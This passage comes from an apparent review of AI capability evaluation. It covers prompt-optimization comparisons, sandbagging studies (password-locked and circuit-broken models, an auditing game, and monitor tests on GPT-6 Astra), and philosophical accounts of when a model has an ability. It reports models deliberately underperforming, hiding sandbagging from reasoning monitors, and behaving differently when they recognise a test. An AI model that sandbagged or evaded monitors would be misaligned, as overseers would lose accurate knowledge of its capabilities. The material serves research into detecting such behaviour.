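Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite moved from third place to first. Its lead over Muse Spark is only about 1 point, less than the expected error on 559 puzzles, so the new order at the top is uncertain. Its 7.6-point gain is much better supported, because four of the six optimizers produced gains of at least 6 points. No optimizer brought any of the bottom five models above 17%, still far behind the top three, so prompt choice explains little of that gap.

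Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is from the same family as Flash Lite, wrote many of the prompts, but this may not explain why Flash Lite gained the most. Two of the successful optimizers only select solved examples and do not use Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Default instructions can also make AI agents look less capable than they are. In June 2026, researchers had agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a poem generator that would please a judge whose preferences were hidden. Each agent could request a limited number of scores from the judge. The researchers then told the agents that near-perfect scores were possible, gave them general advice on searching, and had fresh agents regularly take over the work. These changes roughly doubled the final scores at every limit on score requests. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the note that near-perfect scores were possible alone raised the result from 0.133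 to 0.412 on a normalized scale.

All the agents had the same limit on the number of scores they could get from the judge, but when that limit was 10,000, the agents with the improved setup worked much longer before stopping. The note also told the agents that an average of 4 was far from the best they could do. The researchers compared setups on the same five judges throughout, so some of the best setup's advantage may be luck, though probably not most of it.

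### What a fair comparison needs

The studies differ in how they chose the prompts behind their final comparisons and in how much search each model received.

| Study | Questions used to choose | Search for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Kostiuk and Enevoldsen | The test data | The same 38 to 45 prompts per task |
| Sadjoli and colleagues | Separate questions, except that those for one SAP dataset apparently overlap with the test | Same optimizer settings, one run |
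| Aali and colleagues | Separate questions within each optimizer, but test scores to pick the best of five methods | 13 or 16 trials, depending on the optimizer, one run |
| Lesort and colleagues | Separate puzzles within each optimizer, but test scores to pick the best of six | Same settings, three runs, though one optimizer could not run on Jev |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same questions or different halves, to compare the results | Equal token budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million |

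Picking the best of five or six methods by test score inflates the score much less than picking the best of 40 prompts, but the inflation is easy to avoid. The evaluator can use development questions to make every choice, including which optimizer to use and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and then score each model once on the held-out test.

That test would also need a few hundred questions to detect gains of a few points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

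An equal search budget is harder to define, because models differ in how many tokens they use per answer. In the chess study, with the baseline prompt, Flash Lite used about 460 input and output tokens per position, while Muse Spark used about 8,650. The same token budget would give Flash Lite about 19 times as many attempts. The same amount of money would give it about ten times as many, at the prices Lesort and colleagues paid. Equal numbers of attempts would give Muse Spark far more computation. A company choosing a model for a product may care most about equal cost, while an evaluator concerned with misuse may want to know what each model can do after an extensive search. Both should state the budget, and results at several budgets would show whether the ranking depends on it.

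The searches also involve chance, so an evaluator should repeat them and average the results. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity to estimate as the expected accuracy on new questions after running a given optimizer with a given budget. This quantity depends on both the model and the search, so a ranking based on it may change with a different optimizer, even if every model gets the same budget.

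Equal budgets do not guarantee equally good prompts. Lesort and colleagues tried the best prompt found for each of seven models on the others. The prompt for Flash Lite lowered accuracy for five of the seven other models, so using it for every model would have favoured Flash Lite. The prompt for Jev, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged with its own best optimizer, so the search on DeepSeek had evidently missed a better prompt. An evaluator can catch some of these misses by trying every model's best prompt on all the other models, using the development questions.

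## Hidden abilities and sandbagging: why evaluators optimize inputs

Testing every model with one plain prompt can miss an ability, and if that ability is dangerous, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. An evaluator might still prefer a plain prompt because an optimized one can raise a score in many misleading ways.

Some abilities stay hidden by accident. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. It adds that training meant to remove a dangerous ability often only hides it, so an unusual prompt can still bring it out. Abilities can also be hidden deliberately, which the paper compares to Volkswagen concealing its cars' high emissions. An AI developer could similarly hide what its model can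 do from outside auditors, or the model itself could underperform.

### Sandbagging

A model is sandbagging when it strategically performs worse on an evaluation than it could. It might do this to avoid the restrictions that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would bring.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can sandbag when told to. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered correctly under control instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and its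 written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

Both experiments gave the model an instruction or a reason to fail, so they show that models can sandbag but not how often they do so unprompted. The researchers could also remove the instruction and see what the model was capable of, but an evaluator usually has no such comparison. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to a capability that may be unknown.

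### Models with a known hidden ability

Password-locked models give researchers a case where they know the right answer. Researchers train such a model to show an ability only when a set password is in the prompt, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They can confirm that the ability is there by supplying the password. They then withhold it and see how much of the ability another method brings out. One way to express the result is

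recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues used these models to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples. They locked models with about 7 billion weights on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved programming problem contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so the training must have unlocked an ability already in the weights. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than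 a full solution and is easier to memorize.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from the weaker model Llama 7B as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining errors. It worked less well on mathematics because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward. An evaluator who relied on reinforcement learning could therefore miss an ability in a model that almost always fails.

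Abilities that stay hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The stronger behaviour had also been trained in specifically, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

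*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, neither of which changes the model's weights. Activation steering changes the numbers passing through the network while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to them.

They tested these methods on password-locked models and on a new variant, the circuit-broken model. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses both kinds, an ordinary password lock trains only the model's answers to depend on the password. Circuit breaking also trains the model's internal activations to differ when the password is missing, which should make the lock harder to break.

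On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. The results may differ because a multiple-choice answer takes a single token, whereas a program works only if the model produces good tokens throughout. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

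Many outside evaluators cannot, because they have only black-box access. They might have found the hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions with prompts alone, but they would have missed the circuit-broken model's programming ability. So if many prompts fail to get a model to program, that is weak evidence that the model cannot program, even if the same prompts work well on multiple-choice tests.

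Methods that look inside the network can also require an honest run, which is hard to get from a model that is underperforming. The 2026 study of attention heads compares an honest run with an underperforming one to search for the parts of the model involved in underperformance. The password would produce an honest run from a locked model, but an evaluator who knew it would not need an elicitation method. The study instead uses prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's response and the model continues it. Prefilling needs no training or demonstrations, and it recovers part of the hidden ability.

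### An auditing game with honest models

An evaluator also needs to know how a method affects models that aren't sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and its answers closely resembled those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

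The rules required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task with its password than without it. The password could not contain any information about how to solve the task, so the model could not have learned how to solve it from the password.

In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, it could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 solved examples per test. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability, in percent, that each model was sandbagging.

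| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Honest | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Honest | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because winning required it to report at least 90% confidence in sandbagging for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every honest one.

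Much of the failure in the first phase came from prompting. The team tried few-shot examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses that it did not expect to help an honest model. Many prompts, even unrelated ones, raised the scores of honest models at least as much as those of sandbagging models. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. An 8-point gain on the hacking challenges correctly pointed to Oak, but prompting also produced many false alarms. The team also had too many combinations of prompt, model and task to repeat each run often enough to rule out luck.

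The transcripts also misled the team. An AI agent that analysed them judged Baobab's 49.9% on a hard science test suspicious, partly because it was so close to 50%. The team suspected Yew because it expected Yew to be more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, an honest model the team had been given for comparison, but the two were the same model.

### Fine-tuning raises honest scores too

In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a problem from the same test. This exposed Cedar, which gained the most on the tests where it had underperformed most. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, but a later check showed it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

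Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the single demonstration.

The gains may be inflated because the team trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the largest improvement on the evaluation. This favours lucky results in both honest and sandbagging models.

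Even when a model is sandbagging, its gain in score does not measure how much ability it was hiding. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking challenges from fine-tuning on a demonstration, but only 13 from its password. The demonstration may have taught Oak something, or it may have brought out ability that the password did not.

The team hoped to identify sandbagging models by checking whether their gains carried over to other tests. After fine-tuning on one science problem, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at tic-tac-toe. But a programming demonstration raised the honest Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points on the reasoning tasks, as much as a demonstration from those tasks did. Oak, which underperformed only at hacking, gained nothing at hacking from demonstrations of other tasks. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a model is sandbagging just from whether its gains carry over.

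Methods that examine or disturb the network had similar problems. The team trained classifiers to detect deception from the models' activations. The classifiers gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, since noise might disrupt whatever was holding back their performance. On average, the best accuracy with noise was 1.09 times the original accuracy (standard deviation 0.12) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times (standard deviation 0.08) on tasks where they were not, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

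Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers fine-tune on examples from the test itself. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, because the evaluator does not need to know why the original score was low, but it does not show whether the model can be trusted.

### From a higher score to an accusation

An evaluator who accuses a model of sandbagging because its score jumped is relying on an argument with three steps:

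1. The score rose after the evaluator optimized the input or fine-tuned the model.
2. Therefore, the model already had the ability.
3. Therefore, the model was hiding it.

The rise may be luck, which a test on new questions would reveal.

Even if the rise in score is real, the ability may have come from the input. Optimized soft prompts made a randomly initialized BERT output correct facts, and one demonstration was enough for a model to win at tic-tac-toe. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, and has more opportunity to do so with more examples. The inference that the model already had the ability is safest when the input could not have contained the solution, as with a meaningless password.

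A model that has an ability may also score low without hiding it. The plain prompt may confuse the model, the scoring program may mark correct answers wrong because of their format, or the model may openly refuse to answer.

Finally, something in the model may suppress an ability without any strategy. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this could be true even of Cedar and Oak, which learned to imitate a weaker model and may not represent themselves as underperforming. They place these models between honest models whose abilities a test fails to elicit and models that scheme coherently.

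A jump in score is stronger evidence of sandbagging when sandbagging is more common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and that fine-tuning raises the scores of all 50, and of a fifth of the 950 honest models, by at least 10 points. Only 50 of the 240 large jumps, or 21%, would come from sandbagging models. If only 2% of honest models jumped, this figure would rise to 72%, so a detection method needs testing on honest models as much as on locked ones.

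The absence of a jump does not show that a model has no hidden abilities either. Prompting did not expose Cedar, and no method short of fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's programming ability. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own goals might resist elicitation in ways that password-locked models do not.

### Signs of avoidance in the answers

A low score can itself suggest sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. A person who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance. A person who scores far below chance must be recognizing the correct answers and avoiding them.

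On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 1,000 tests. A score of 12 would be strong evidence that the model knows more than it shows. The evaluator would first have to check that every response named one of the four options, because unreadable answers usually count as wrong.

The study found that small models instructed to underperform favored certain answer positions and did not avoid the correct answers. A model that always picks option C will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly distributed across four options, so the below-chance test would miss it. The test would also miss a model like Cedar, which imitates a weaker model that does better than chance.

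Another approach is to ask the same questions under different descriptions. *Propensities Please* compares accuracy with and without a note that presents each question as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation, with consequences for models that do well. If accuracy is lower with the note, the result without it shows that the model can do better, so the evaluator needs no outside estimate of its ability. But a model that underperforms equally in both conditions would show no difference.

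### Checks on current models

IAPS's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gave reasons to doubt that this method will keep working.

OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, still far too high for sandbagging to be detected by checking for below-chance scores. OpenAI then used a second model to check the reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models were also instructed to avoid detection, this monitor flagged nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately missed, but fewer than 11% of those that GPT-6 Astra deliberately missed. On a programming test with the same instructions,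 it caught none of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging.

The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system flagged almost none of the sandbagging on WMDP for either model, even with access to the whole transcript. The system is not designed specifically to detect sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

These results concern what the models can do when instructed, not what they tend to do. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but did not ask it to avoid detection, the monitor caught it sandbagging about as often as when the instructions did not mention monitoring.

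Other checks look for sandbagging that nobody requested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026. According to the summary page *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts of the model's evaluations for signs of sandbagging, such as deliberate inaccuracy. The 597 transcripts on biology came from a version trained only to be helpful, because the final version was more likely to refuse those questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no overt signs of sandbagging in an earlier review of its own testing runs. Such reviews can find a model that makes odd mistakes or writes about underperforming, but Cedar did neither in any transcript the blue team examined.

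Outside evaluators have also received more access. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) could use the model's raw reasoning and a version that OpenAI called "railfree".

A model could behave differently when it recognizes a test, which makes any of these checks harder to interpret. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

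Refusals are easier to handle because evaluators can see them and report a range of scores. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer given for safety reasons as correct, the score rose to 90.0%. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether the model exceeded it depended on how 16 questions were counted. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. It also describes its capability evaluations in general as lower bounds, since better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability.

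## When does a model have a capability?

Anyone who reports a score as a lower bound on a model's abilities is relying on a short argument:

1. Some input makes the model pass a test.
2. Any model that passes under some input has the ability that the test measures.
3. Therefore, the model has the ability.

Optimization often makes premise 1 easy to satisfy, so the argument depends on premise 2. In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin suggested that machine-learning practitioners mostly work with a version of this premise. In their version, a model has an ability if there are some conditions, including a prompt, under which it succeeds reliably across many questions.

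### Four ways to pass

Premise 2 gives the wrong result when the prompt contains an answer key. A model that can only match question numbers and copy letters would count as able to do chemistry if its prompt included the key to a chemistry exam.

Untrained transformers cause a bigger problem, because with Hsu and Lai's soft prompts, a single random network can approximate any function in a broad class. By premise 2, that network has all of these abilities at once, and so does almost every other random network that is wide enough. We could then learn almost nothing about a network's weights from a list of its abilities.

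Success with a short hint can be evidence that a model has a capability. Suppose a trained model fails to convert 90 kilometres per hour into metres per second, but succeeds on this and similar questions when the prompt adds "convert the distance and the time separately". This hint is acceptable because it stays the same for every question and gives only part of the method. The model must still get the conversion factors and the arithmetic from its weights. Other short hints can give away the answer, since a single word is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

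A student may know the answer to a question but need it rephrased. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that another person believes something untrue. The child may fail only because she doesn't understand the wording. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. An awkward prompt format or a limit on output can similarly hurt a language model's performance. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

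The same text points out that comparisons with people can be unfair, because human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question. Helpful prompts can make them fairer, but rephrasing the question can give away the answer, as when a teacher asks, "Will she look in the basket, where she left it?"

### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin tried to repair premise 2 with an idea that philosophers have discussed since the early 20th century. On the simplest version, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this as follows:

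A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

The background conditions include the prompt, the rule for splitting text into tokens and the procedure for choosing output tokens. The model consists only of its architecture and weights. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for output that is best explained as directed at the task, and they leave open whether models have intentions.

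One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task uses only the model's behaviour. Its output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

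Suppose the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57". The answer is still correct, but it would be the same for any other numbers, so the model isn't trying to add. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, a correct answer is luck, and rewording the question will probably change it. A model can also try to add and fail, for instance by consistently getting the carried digit wrong.

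The evaluator discards the answers that fail this test and calculates how often the rest are correct. If a model refuses 150 of 200 questions and gets 48 of the other 50 right, it scores 24% overall but 96% when it tries. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting such a figure when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. In this example, the 50 questions it answered may have been the easy ones.

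They set no fixed threshold for reliability. A program that picks every token at random will occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. For some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, even one success may be concerning.

The evaluator also has to decide which questions belong to the same task. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. This question fits both a task that people find hard, checking large numbers for factors, and a very easy one, recognizing that any large number ending in 0 is composite. A correct answer does not show which task a model can do, but testing it on numbers with other final digits would.

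The conditional analysis explains several common findings. Few-shot examples can make a model try the intended task instead of another one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed when it tries. Safety training mostly reduces how often a model tries to do harmful things, without removing the ability.

Sandbagging is harder to handle. A password-locked model that imitates a weaker one may give wrong answers that vary from question to question and persist when a question is reworded, so it counts as trying and failing under the behavioural test. It still has the ability under the definition, because it succeeds under one set of background conditions, when it is given the password. But an evaluator who never finds those conditions will wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

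Harding and Sharadin also discuss a model whose safety training works so well that no prompt can make it try a task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say it can do the task. They suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, this means having some real probability of producing the necessary text.

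### Can a soft prompt make a model try?

The behavioural test detects simple answer keys. If the evaluator rewrites question 17 but keeps its number, the model copies the same letter as before, which shows that its answer does not depend on the question's content.

It also rules out the untrained transformer whose prompt encodes the answers only for 0 to 3, because changing 5 to 6 does not change its answer. But a longer prompt could encode the answers for 0 to 999. If users ask only about those numbers, the transformer's answer will change whenever it should. It would then pass the behavioural test and succeed reliably, so it would count as able to tell odd from even in that setting.

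Harding and Sharadin accept a similar result for a person. They imagine an appraiser, Kevin, who has memorized which of a set of vases are forgeries. Kevin lacks a general ability to detect forgeries, but he does have the ability to detect them in a job where no other vases ever appear. Kevin's information is in his memory, whereas the network's is in the prompt. Under the definition, the prompt is a background condition, but the resulting ability still counts as the model's.

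They anticipate the objection that a contrived prompt could contain the answers, and reply that evaluators need only consider conditions under which the model tries to do the task. This excludes prompts that make the model do something recognizably different, such as repeating a number, but not prompts that contain a working solution.

One possible fix is to change the prompt as well as the question, but this test would exclude some models that have the capability. If the evaluator reverses the labels encoded in the soft prompt, the untrained network will call odd numbers even, which suggests that it is averaging labels rather than working out which numbers are odd. But some large language models also follow reversed labels when classifying film reviews, even though they can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones without any examples.

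An evaluator could also look inside the network, which Harding and Sharadin allow because behaviour alone may not show what best explains an output. In Hsu and Lai's network, the evaluator would find a weighted average of the labels in the prompt. Whether computing this average counts as trying to tell odd from even depends on how strictly one reads "best explained". The conditional analysis excludes lucky and irrelevant successes well, but it does not settle who should get credit for a solution in the prompt.

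A rival account from 2026 treats capabilities as dispositions, which are stable properties like the fragility of glass. To measure one, evaluators first propose which features of the situation affect success and find independent ways to measure them. They then record how the probability of success changes as those features vary. For addition, they might find that accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. They could also plot accuracy against the amount of help in the prompt. A trained model's curve might start high with no help, while an untrained network's would start near chance and rise only as the prompt supplied more of the solution. Evaluators then wouldn't have to give a yes-or-no answer, but they would still need a way to measure help.

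### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem when they asked which physical objects carry out computations. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

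Putnam considers an object such as a rock over seven minutes. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam labels the states in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7 as A and those in minutes 2, 4 and 6 as B. Under this labelling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. With different labels, it could match any other automaton.

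Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), similarly claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concludes that something is a computer only relative to someone who interprets its physical states as symbols. Like Putnam's labels, an optimized prompt and decode step are an interpretation someone chooses in order to get the right result.

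Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels reproduce only a single run. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received different inputs. Putnam chose the labels after the rock had gone through its states, so they don't cover any other run. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by optimizing a prompt on a set of questions and reporting the score on the same questions.

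Some philosophers doubt that unrealized possibilities should matter for consciousness. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that blocking a connection a system isn't using would hardly change its conscious experience. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), rejects Chalmers's reply without defending Putnam's full conclusion. Either way, these possibilities matter for capability, because an evaluator wants to know how a model would answer questions it hasn't received yet.

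Correct responses to every possible input do not show which computation produced them. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether each input is prime but outputs zero regardless. If the first machine also has a dial and a complete record of its inputs, we can label its states so that it formally implements the second. Chalmers avoids this result by requiring a system's separate parts to interact in the same way as the parts of the computation it implements.

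These requirements exclude the rock but not an untrained transformer with a soft prompt. Someone writes the prompt in advance, the transformer responds to new questions, and its parts carry out the weighted average. It is unclear how much of the task the prompt's author has already done.

### Aaronson's waterfall test

Aaronson's reply to Putnam and Searle is about how much of a computation is done by a physical system and how much by the program that translates its inputs and outputs. Suppose someone wants to use a waterfall to choose chess moves. A program must translate each chess position into a starting state of the water, then translate the water's final state into a move. Some labelling of the states will always produce a good move, but Aaronson thinks any program that could find it would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself.

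This suggests testing whether an equally good algorithm exists without access to the waterfall. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, another plays as well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

The reasoning comes from complexity theory, where researchers compare problems by translating one into another. The comparison is meaningless if the translation is powerful enough to solve the first problem without using the second, so complexity theorists limit the translation's resources, for example by allowing it very little memory. Aaronson also warns that an unusual encoding can hide the answer in the input. For example, finding the prime factors of a number is trivial if the input already lists them.

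The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* shows that even a list of consecutive integers can "implement" any program if step 1 corresponds to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. That mapping merely lists the steps of the computation, but according to the post, other mappings can be constructed without doing the whole computation.

For a frozen model, the translator consists of the encode step, the prompt and the decode step, and the network takes the place of the waterfall. The program that replaces the network should use only about as much time and memory as the translator, and no more labelled data than the prompt search used. Without these limits, it could contain a copy of the network, which would always do equally well. The table applies this test to four cases.

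| Network and input | Possible replacement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Any model with an answer key | A program that looks up question numbers | Equally good |
| Random transformer with Hsu and Lai's prompt | The kernel estimator, with the same examples | Almost the same error |
| Random image networks, reprogrammed for handwritten digits by blending | A linear classifier trained on the pixels | About 92% for the classifier and 72% to 92% for the networks |
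| Trained BERT with OptiPrompt's soft prompts | Naive Bayes, with the same training facts | 24.6% for Naive Bayes and 48.6% for BERT |

In the first three cases, the network is unnecessary for the score. The replacement for the random transformer also takes little computation, since computing the estimate takes roughly as many steps as writing out the prompt. BERT does much better than Naive Bayes, which is evidence that BERT's weights contribute something, though not proof, because another replacement might do better than Naive Bayes. An evaluator can show that a network is unnecessary by finding one good replacement, but failing to find one only makes it more likely that the network contributes.

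The hint about converting distance and time separately passes easily, because a small program that has only that hint cannot do the conversions. It lacks the conversion factors and any method of arithmetic.

### When water does help

Aaronson's conjecture about chess is plausible, but a physical system that nobody designed as a computer can still do useful work. In 2003, two researchers used motors to make waves in a tank of water, filmed the surface, and gave the processed images to a simple linear classifier. *Classical and Quantum Physical Reservoir Computing for Onboard Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) counts this as one of the first demonstrations of physical reservoir computing.

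A reservoir is a fixed system that turns each input into a large set of numbers. According to *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023), a linear layer then uses these numbers to reconstruct the answer. Only that layer needs training, but the paper also examines whether tuning the properties of a simulated water surface can make it a better reservoir.

One task in the 2003 experiment was XOR, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier with inputs x and y outputs 1 if ax + by exceeds a threshold t. XOR requires

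a > t, b > t, a + b ≤ t and 0 ≤ t

The first two conditions give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, a + b is also greater than t, which contradicts the third condition. So no linear classifier can compute XOR from x and y alone. A linear classifier that also receives the product xy can compute XOR as x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Interference between the waves gives the classifier nonlinear combinations like xy.

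The researchers also used 20 recordings of a person saying "zero" and 20 of a person saying "one". The classifier's accuracy was about 99% with the water and 75% with the raw recordings. It was trained on these same recordings, so the figures do not show how well it would recognize new ones.

The water therefore helped, even though it contained no information about XOR or speech. This doesn't refute Aaronson's conjecture about chess, and an ordinary computer can calculate XOR in one step without water. The result of the waterfall test depends on what the replacement is allowed to do. The water adds something essential if the replacement is a linear classifier, but almost nothing if it is a general-purpose computer. This matters in practice because, according to the 2024 review, later water-based systems did complex calculations with only low-power microcontrollers.

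Hsu and Lai compare their method to reservoir computing, with the untrained transformer as the reservoir. Unlike reservoir computing, their method leaves the final layer alone and controls the network through its input. Given the examples, writing the prompt only requires solving linear equations. The frozen network then calculates exponentials and weighted averages for each new question, which a linear translator could not do.

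A random network can do real computation for a task without containing any knowledge of the task, much as a pocket calculator contributes to a tax return without containing any tax law. If an untrained network passes a test, then passing does not require anything learned in training, though the network may still have contributed to the result. To credit a trained model with knowledge or skill, an evaluator needs to show that the model's trained weights contributed more than random weights could.

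### The model together with its prompt and user

We can avoid the dispute over credit by assigning the capability to the whole system. A model with a conversion table can convert units, whether the table is in the weights or the prompt. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between what a model can do and what a user can do with it. For example, a model might be unable to create malware by itself, but inexperienced programmers could still use it to do so.

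Estimates of misuse risk should consider the model and its user together. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington research institute, points out that the same model can create very different risks for a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organization and a state programme. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The guide compares the path to harm to a ladder, with each actor already having some of the rungs. The model adds some of the missing rungs, and the danger depends on how many are still missing.

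This approach still has to account for what the user contributes. Suppose a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task rises from 1% to 20% with a model's help, while an expert's rises from 60% to 62%. The expert with the model is the more capable system, but the model helps the novice much more. If an expert must write the whole procedure into the prompt before the model can repeat it, the model adds little. Once someone publishes that prompt, a novice can use it too, but might then need only the prompt and not the model.

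The evaluator should therefore state who the user is, what tools, prompts and access to the model they have, and how much searching they can do.

A company that plans to use a model with a fixed prompt and filter should also evaluate the combined system. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The filtered product lacks the harmful ability, but the underlying model still has it, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer deciding how carefully to protect the weights should therefore test the model without the filter.

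For other purposes, such as investigating sandbagging, the evaluator needs to separate the model's contribution from the prompt's. A researcher comparing two training methods, for instance, wants to know what each method put into the weights.

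## Measuring how much the input supplied

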